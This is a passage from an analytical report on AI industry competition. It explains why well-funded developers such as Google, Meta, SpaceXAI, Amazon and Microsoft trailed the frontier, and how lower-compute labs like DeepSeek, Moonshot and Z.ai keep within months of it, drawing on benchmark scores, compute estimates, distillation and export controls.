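Like Meta, other rich companies have trailed developers that own far less. Google was far behind in 2023. SpaceXAI, called xAI until SpaceX bought it in 2026, nearly caught the frontier in 2025 and then fell back. Amazon and Microsoft have never come close to the top of the index with a model of their own. The table uses scores Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026 and compares each model with the best one any other company had released by the same day.

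| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Points behind the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 114.7 | 11.5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | 1.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 ahead |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 12.6 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 |
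| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok-2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 5.9 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 4.1 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | December 2024 | 123.9 | 12.8 |
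| Microsoft | Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | 5.6 |

Each point represents a longer lag in the table's early rows, because the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived. Meta's one-point gap in July 2024 was a lag of about two months. The table also measures each company's gap on the day of its own release, which is a favorable time for that company. Two weeks after Muse Spark came out, GPT-5.5 Pro widened Meta's gap from six points to nine.

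### How much of a company's compute reaches its AI lab

Amazon's capital spending in 2025 was about $131 billion, Alphabet's (Google's parent) about $91 billion and Meta's about $72 billion. Microsoft spent about $88 billion in the year to June 2025. By comparison, OpenAI's whole cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion. But much of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft bought was used for things other than building frontier models.

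Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks mainly to the TPU chips it designs. The total was about five million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's supply. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with search, advertising and other products. Epoch attributes 1.58 million H100-equivalents to DeepMind, a little under a third of Google's total.

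Meta owned about 2.3 million. Outside estimates from mid-2025, cited by Epoch AI, suggest that about half of its compute went to frontier AI and half to the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Those systems are also large AI models, and they already make money. Google and Meta both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses, so moving chips from recommendations to research could reduce their revenue.

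Outsiders know much less about Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI judges their in-house labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumes they use much less compute, but it has no good estimate of either company's compute. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, the large language model it showed in August 2025, on about 15,000 H100s, at a time when SpaceXAI had a cluster of about 200,000 chips.

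The compute that Google and Meta devote to other uses doesn't explain why they lagged. Excluding that compute, DeepMind had about as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic.

### Google: two labs and a cautious company

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and Alphabet's capital spending was already above $30 billion in 2022. Yet PaLM 2, which Google released two months after GPT-4, scored 11.5 points lower in Epoch's data. PaLM 2's score is very uncertain (106 to 127), but Gemini 1.0 Pro was still nine points behind GPT-4 in December 2023. Epoch's data doesn't include Google's largest Gemini model of that generation.

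Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough, had not invested enough in scaling up compute, and had been too scared to release chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. His point about scaling is consistent with Epoch's estimate that training PaLM 2 took about a third as many operations as training GPT-4, even though Google almost certainly owned much more compute than OpenAI could rent.

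Google also had two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which trained large models separately. In March 2022 DeepMind published a result known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text. A model made the best use of a given amount of compute when it was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each of its parameters. A week later, other Google researchers published the original PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had been trained on fewer than two tokens for each. DeepMind had worked out how to use compute better while another part of the company was finishing an expensive model the old way. Google merged the labs in April 2023.

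Google was also cautious about releasing chatbots. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Google had announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 without releasing it to the public. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, left that year after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. By the end of 2023, all eight co-authors had left.

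This looks like the replacement effect, but the insiders talked about reputation, not lost search advertising. Google may well have worried about advertising too. If so, the worry didn't last, since Google began putting AI-written answers at the top of its search results in 2024.

Google recovered quickly once it had merged its AI labs and had a reason to hurry. Gemini 1.5 Pro was within two points of the frontier thirteen months after the merger, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March 2025. Money also helped Google regain talent. It brought Shazeer back in August 2024 through a deal with his start-up, Character.AI, that reportedly cost $2.7 billion.

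Google then slipped again. Its best score in August 2026 came from its cheaper Flash line, because it had not released a larger model since February. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes repeated delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro but notes that Google has a record of overtaking its rivals with a new generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro entered Artificial Analysis's index in first place, four points ahead, though on Epoch's index it was 1.6 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex. In July 2026 Alphabet said it had started its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4, which has since come out and is among the strongest public models.

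### Meta: late to reasoning models

Meta had almost caught up by July 2024. Over the next nine months its best score rose by four points, while the frontier rose by more than fourteen. The biggest change in the field during that time was the arrival of reasoning models, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wasn't one.

Maverick's 11.6-point gap on Epoch's scores splits roughly into two parts. Maverick was 4.6 points behind GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model at the time, which scored 137.6. GPT-4.5 was 7 points behind the best reasoning model. DeepSeek's results give a similar figure for the gain from reasoning training. Its V3 model scored almost exactly the same as Maverick, and R1, which DeepSeek made by adding reasoning training to V3, scored 6.6 points higher. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, more than two months before Maverick, and trained it with far less compute than Meta owned. Over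 half of Meta's lag probably came from releasing Maverick without reasoning training.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, blamed the organisation for Meta's lag. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that its model builders had stuck to safe, proven ideas. He also said they had "fudged" Llama 4's results a little by using different versions for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had just left to start a company based on a rival approach to AI, so resentment may have coloured some of his account. But a preference for proven ideas would explain why Meta was slow to adopt a new approach.

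Meta had also lost talent. Its first Llama paper had fourteen authors, and by May 2025 eleven had left the company, several for Mistral. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, for about $14 billion, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages and, according to Epoch, hand-delivered soup to some of them.

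Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an investor's essay from that summer, treats the hiring drive as proof that large clusters weren't enough and that talent had become the bottleneck. It names a new group of labs that claimed talent as their main advantage, including Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer had founded a few months earlier. Thinking Machines and Meta's new team have both since released models, which allows a rough comparison. In July 2026 the best Thinking Machines model scored 150.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154.3. Both teams were newly assembled from sought-after researchers, and the richer one was about three and a half months ahead. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that Meta's compute helped once the company had the people to use it.

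Meta's gap to the frontier fell from 22 points in December 2025 to 6 in April 2026, with almost all of the drop coming in the jump to Muse Spark. The gap hasn't shrunk steadily since, and was 7.3 points in August. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a larger model as the next step on the company's "scaling ladder" and claimed state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agent tasks. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, accepts the claim. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, is more careful, attributing it to Meta and calling the models an important test of its investments. The claim also covers only agent tasks, not overall performance.

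### SpaceXAI: more chips than it could use

SpaceXAI turned money into data centres faster than anyone. It deployed Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days and Colossus 2 in 91, according to an industry guide by Digital Applied (2026). The company started late, in 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, but it had caught up two years later, when Grok 4 was 0.6 points from first place.

SpaceX's filing to sell shares shows that its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Capital spending on the business was $12.7 billion that year and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (*xAI burned $6.4B last year*, 2026).

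In May 2026, SpaceXAI's best model was at least four points behind the frontier, and the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and made up over half of the compute at SpaceXAI's two main sites at the end of 2025. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that it had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold a year. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The annual payment is nearly five times what SpaceXAI's AI business earned in 2025.

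Several people have explained why a company chasing the frontier would rent out so many chips:

- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that training had already moved to Colossus 2, in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.
- Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* blames Colossus 1's mixture of chip types, which made it inefficient for training. Its headline goes too far in saying that Colossus 1 couldn't train Grok, since the company trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 there.
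- SpaceX's own filing, which *Anthropic to Pay xAI $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute Capacity* quotes, says the deal lets it "monetize unused compute capacity".
- Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, Anthropic would be the last company it rented servers to.

These explanations are compatible. The most important fact is that SpaceXAI had unused compute, because it had bought chips faster than it could use them to build better models or find customers for them. This is strong evidence that something other than compute was holding it back.

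Problems with staff and organisation are the most likely reasons xAI has lagged. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026. Musk wrote in March that xAI hadn't been built right the first time and was being rebuilt from the foundations. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that the company turned to Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for help with its July model.

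SpaceXAI's lag is also easier to explain than Meta's was. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five largest developers at the end of 2025, and its gap to OpenAI in August was within the range that the lag formula gives for that amount. But a compute shortage is becoming a weaker explanation, because Colossus 2 alone now has nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in total in December 2025.

### Amazon and Microsoft: renting to the leaders

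Amazon's Nova Pro scored lower in December 2024 than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, though the error bars overlap. Also in December 2024, Amazon set up a lab to pursue human-level AI. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* reports that the lab closed about 18 months later, after both its head, David Luan, and the executive in charge of Amazon's wider AI effort had left. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* reports the departure of Luan, whom Amazon had paid to recruit through a deal with Luan's start-up, Adept.

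Amazon had also spread its effort thinly. In July 2026, it stopped developing several products, including a high-end text model, a mixed-media model, a video generator and an image generator (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). It moved the resources to a single new model under Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had joined in 2024.

That model, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 with open weights. Amazon (2026) published Ergo's results on twelve tests alongside those of rival models. Ergo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, on all twelve, but beat GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on only three. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, compared with 81% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was widest on very long tasks, where Ergo passed 21% and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73%. These results put Ergo roughly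 three to seven months behind OpenAI, though Amazon chose the tests and three of them are private. An analyst quoted by Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

Microsoft's record has a simpler explanation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said in November 2025 that its contract with OpenAI had limited the size of the models it could train until the two companies renegotiated that autumn. Before then, Microsoft mostly built small models. Phi-4 had only 14 billion parameters, yet it scored seven points higher than Nova Pro and about the same as Grok-2. Microsoft used its limited compute well, but for years it had agreed to terms that kept it from testing what it could do with more.

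Both companies have another profitable use for their chips. Amazon forecasts $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and much of the resulting compute goes to customers, including Anthropic. Amazon can't rent out the chips it gives its own researchers. Its incentive resembles that of Arrow's monopolist, except that its existing business is renting compute to the companies its own model would compete with.

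### Which causes the evidence supports

| Cause | Google, 2023 | Meta, 2025 | SpaceXAI, 2026 | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute committed to other uses | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong technical bet | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Organisation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Little evidence |
| Loss of talent | Partly | Yes | Probably | Yes | Little evidence |
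| Late start | No | Only on reasoning | Yes, but it caught up | Partly | Yes, by contract |
| Protecting an existing business | Its reputation | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Explanations based on technical mistakes are the best supported, because anyone can check the dates and scores. Explanations that blame organisation or talent deserve more suspicion, because people look for internal trouble at companies that are behind and tend to forgive it at companies that are ahead. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and most of the staff threatened to quit before he returned, but GPT-4 was then in the middle of its 352 days in first place. OpenAI's chief technology officer left in September 2024, the month the company began a 200-day lead.

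### Does capital work with a delay?

Another reading of these cases is that money does buy the lead, but slowly. Google took less than two years to get from PaLM 2 to first place, and SpaceXAI took two years to get from nothing to within a point of first place. Meta nearly halved its gap to the leader between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and Amazon's lag has fallen from nearly two years to a few months. Meta could spend $14 billion on a fresh start after its mistakes, whereas a small developer might not have survived them.

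The idea that capital takes time to work is convincing as an explanation of how lagging developers recover, but it explains less well who leads. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI each got within two points of the best rival between May 2024 and July 2025, but by August 2026 each was more than five points behind. If capital were simply slow to take effect, the gaps should have kept closing as spending grew. Google has had more compute than anyone for the whole period but has spent 39 days in first place. Its rivals were also increasing their spending, and they were improving while Google caught up.

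Another explanation is that Amazon and Microsoft didn't need to win, because they had backed the companies that did. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Amazon's profit for the first quarter of 2026 included a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake. In April 2026, the business newsletter Stratechery predicted that OpenAI would also focus on Amazon's cloud, which would give Amazon a share of the income from both leaders.

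Amazon tried for two years to build a strong model of its own, and its backing of Anthropic partly made up for the weak results. Amazon's money helped Anthropic produce a leading model while Amazon's own lab was failing, so the money mattered a great deal even though the company that supplied it didn't have the best model. Google has hedged in the same way by renting chips to Anthropic and pledging to invest up to $40 billion in the company, whose models have outscored Google's since early 2026.

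## How do developers with a tenth of the compute stay within months of the frontier?

Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model when it came out in December 2026. Four weeks earlier, Moonshot, a Chinese start-up with a small fraction of Amazon's money, had released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the date a proprietary model first reached its score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ergo was 175 days behind on the day its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

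DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai have produced strong models on small budgets. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of only seven months between 2023 and late 2025. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was never shorter than four months. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

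Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't, so the lag of open-weight models roughly measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. From January to May 2026 it averaged four months, or 8 points on the capabilities index, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if, given the statistical uncertainty, it has at least a 5% chance of being better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of task that models can complete.

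### How much efficiency the lag implies

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of about eleven months for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Chinese developers lagged by seven months on average. Effective compute grows by 12^(7/12), or 4.3-fold, in seven months, so they performed as if the leaders had 4.3 times as much compute as they did, instead of ten times. They must have got about 10/4.3 = 2.3 times as much out of each unit of compute as the leaders.

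The result depends heavily on the growth rate and on which lag is right:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Efficiency advantage implied by a 4-month lag | By a 7-month lag | By a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8× | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 12× | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 40× | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A figure below 1 means the follower used its compute less well than the leader. With the newer estimate of fortyfold growth, a tenfold compute gap predicts a lag of almost exactly seven months, which leaves very little of the lag unexplained.

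Z.ai allows a check against actual spending. In Epoch AI's data, its GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Z.ai spent about $184 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, or roughly $370 million a year, while OpenAI spent around $8 billion, about 22 times as much. Given the eight-month lag, Z.ai got about four times as much out of its compute as OpenAI did if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and about twice as much if it grows fortyfold. Z.ai probably spent more later in the year, which would lower both figures.

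### Do benchmarks flatter followers?

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier at its release in April 2026 range from two to eight months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that V4 scored about as well as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. On CAISI's own suite, which it fixed in advance and which includes non-public tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

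V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, scoring 96–97% against 96–100%, but trailed far behind on two less public tests. It scored 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen. Secrecy explains only part of the difference, because the mathematics contests were also too easy to separate the two models.

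Other comparisons lean the same way. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On Artificial Analysis's main index, V4 was only 2.2 months behind, according to the tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*

But private tests don't always widen the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on a fully private set of office tasks, such as building spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second with 1,543 points, between Claude Fable 5 (1,574) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501). Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task, though, and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

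Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with other models on tasks that include turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

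Z.ai's models have done better on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's level from six to seven months earlier.

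Followers' lag is therefore probably longer than four months, and it could be longer still because leaders keep some of their best models private. It also varies a lot by skill. If the private benchmarks are right and the lag is eight to ten months, the implied efficiency advantage is less than twofold at twelvefold growth and disappears at fortyfold growth.

### Inventing better methods

In an April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers three ways for a poorer developer to get more out of its compute. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

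DeepSeek has invented methods that other developers now use. One compresses what a model stores about the text it has already read, which saves memory. Another simplifies reinforcement learning by comparing several of a model's answers to the same question, so the developer doesn't need to train a second model to judge them. A developer short of compute has a strong reason to look for such savings. It can also try unproven designs more readily, because a failed training run costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI.

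There are stronger arguments that richer developers are better placed to invent new methods. They can run more experiments at scale and pay researchers more, and Chinese researchers who move to American institutions mostly stay there. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and reasoning models. Ho concludes that invention, if anything, favours the developers with the most compute.

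DeepSeek's models still show that better methods can produce large gains with little extra compute. In Epoch AI's data, V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 133.1. V3.2, released less than a year later, took about a quarter more compute, 4.2 × 10^24 operations, and scored 146.5. That 13-point gain is about what the frontier gains in a year. But much of it came from reasoning training, which OpenAI had introduced.

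### What DeepSeek's models cost

In its technical report on V3, the model from which it made its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for the final training run would cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek said that this left out earlier research and experiments, and it doesn't include salaries either. Even so, after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, many people quoted the figure as proof that a frontier model costs a few million dollars. At the pay Epoch reports for DeepSeek's junior researchers, a hundred of them would cost $10–20 million a year, or 1.8 to 3.6 times as much as the run.

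Z.ai and MiniMax give a better idea of the full cost, because they had to publish their accounts. Epoch AI estimates that each made a model in 2025 with about as much training compute as R1. At DeepSeek's price per operation, the final run for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 would have cost about $7 million, or about 4% of what Z.ai spent on research compute in the first half of the year. MiniMax spent about $141 million on research compute in nine months. DeepSeek hasn't published its accounts, but its total was probably closer to these amounts than to $5.6 million.

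DeepSeek was still efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and if better methods cut the compute needed for training tenfold a year, that delay accounts for a factor of about 2.3. The remaining fourfold difference could come from DeepSeek's skill or from an error in the o1 figure, which assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute afterwards.

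### Copying the leaders' methods

A follower saves money if it can learn what worked without paying for the experiments that failed. Knowing that something is possible also helps developers decide where to put their effort. After Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team working from a rough description of the design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute as DeepMind. But RoseTTAFold was less accurate, averaging about 80% on a standard measure compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

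Reasoning models spread even faster, and DeepSeek released one before Anthropic did. But richer developers can copy too, and often more quickly. Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning training internally about two weeks after the announcement. When DeepSeek publishes a method, OpenAI and Google can use it with ten times as much compute. Staff who change jobs also carry knowledge in both directions, such as from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral and from universities to the big developers.

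Copying is also slow. Even a follower that fully understood a new model's methods on release day would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's customers on 23 October, 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched on Raschka's measure. Moonshot must have had most of what it needed before it could study Fable 5.1.

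The economic evidence on spillovers is only loosely relevant, but it doesn't suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute. Ho cites a paper that found a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. MiniMax and Z.ai also wouldn't need to spend so much on experiments if they could copy the leading developers' results.

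### Training on stronger models' outputs

A follower can pay for access to a leader's model, collect its answers, and train its own model on them. The industry calls this distillation, though strictly the term means training a small model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Customers normally can't see those probabilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. It alleged that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's answers. Epoch agrees with Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, that this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

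DeepSeek's experiment with R1 shows what a smaller model can learn this way. It had R1 write about 800,000 worked examples and trained several existing models on them, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a hard mathematics contest for school students), MATH (easier contest problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
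|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but very little of its science knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The compute savings therefore look much larger on MATH than on a broad set of skills. Even the 32-billion-parameter model, nearly as large as the part of R1 that runs at any one time, lost more than nine points on GPQA.

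Ho's other evidence is patchy, but it suggests that distillation cuts the compute needed by several times across a broad range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only 56% of comparisons.

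Of the three methods, only this one clearly helps the poorer developer more, because the leader can't buy access to a better model than its own. Ho guesses, with little confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns to reason across many kinds of task partly by trial and error. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users, which a follower can't copy from a model's outputs.

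A leader can also refuse to sell access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this about five months later. Z.ai probably couldn't have collected many of Mythos's outputs for training. It could have used outputs from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold from April and which AISI also found to be a large advance in hacking, so the case doesn't rule out distillation. But withholding Mythos didn't stop a follower from gaining its most dangerous ability within months.

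### What export controls have done to the compute gap

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips to comply with the first version of the rules. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

Nobody has measured how much of the compute gap export controls cause, because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have bought without them. MiniMax couldn't have matched Anthropic's compute even with unrestricted access to chips, because its whole budget was a small fraction of Anthropic's compute bill. The controls probably matter more for richer companies such as Alibaba. Its Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, took an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, fewer than Epoch AI estimates for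 GPT-4, which was released two and a half years earlier.

The gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown since 2023, but not dramatically, which Epoch AI thinks is why the capability gap has stayed about the same. It expects the compute gap to widen in the near term as American developers open data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Chinese developers can offset part of the shortage by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud, and China may eventually make enough of its own. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. Lags measured since then are mixed. Moonshot's fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro in November, while Z.ai's lag in cybersecurity was about the same or slightly longer.

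Even a much larger compute gap would lengthen the lag only modestly. Each doubling of the gap adds about 2.3 months if effective compute grows fortyfold a year, or 3.3 months if it grows twelvefold. If export controls widened the gap from tenfold to twentyfold, Chinese models would trail by another two or three months.

A chip shortage can hurt a developer's business sooner than it hurts its models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Moonshot published the model's weights, which let other companies run it on their own chips. This spreads the model more widely, but Moonshot loses some of the revenue that could have paid for its next one.

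### Catching up and overtaking

Copying and distillation take a follower to roughly where the leader was some months ago. To overtake the leader, the follower needs a better method that the leader lacks, or the leader has to waste its advantage.

Followers have often benefited from richer developers' mistakes. For example, Kimi K3 ranked above models from three richer developers on Epoch's index in August 2026. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, so Moonshot had passed both OpenAI and Google. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

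That is the closest any Chinese developer has come to the lead, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 seventeen days later. By 3 December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka used and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. No Chinese model has held first place on Epoch's index.

Ho doesn't rule out that a poorer developer could take the lead after a breakthrough as large as reasoning training. DeepSeek came fairly close with reasoning training itself. Its R1 model came out five weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first public reasoning model, and scored only about two points lower. But OpenAI, which had invented the method, was in first place throughout.

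## Will AI that does AI research make compute decisive?

Meta, Google and SpaceXAI all had plenty of chips when they fell behind, and the most likely reasons involve people. At the time, people did nearly all AI research. AI agents, which can write code, run experiments and work for hours without supervision, now do a growing part of it. Agents run on chips, so a developer that is short of good researchers may soon be able to make up for the shortage with compute. If so, capital will matter more than it did from 2023 to 2026.

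### Compute and labour in research

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. For AI, the two main inputs are research labour *L* and the compute available for experiments, *K*. A common version combines them into a single research input:

research input = *L*^*a* × *K*^(1−*a*)

where *a* is the weight of labour. Suppose two developers have equal staff and one has twice the compute. With equal weights (*a* = 0.5), the richer one's research input is 2^0.5 = 1.41 times its rival's. If agents replace the staff, the richer developer can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments, so its research input is 2 times its rival's.

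The formula fixes how easily compute can stand in for researchers. A more general one lets this vary:

research input = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a developer that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, adding more of one helps little without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, this formula becomes the first one. The table gives the richer developer's research input as a multiple of its rival's when both have the same human staff.

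| σ | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 |
| Infinite | 1.50 | 5.50 |

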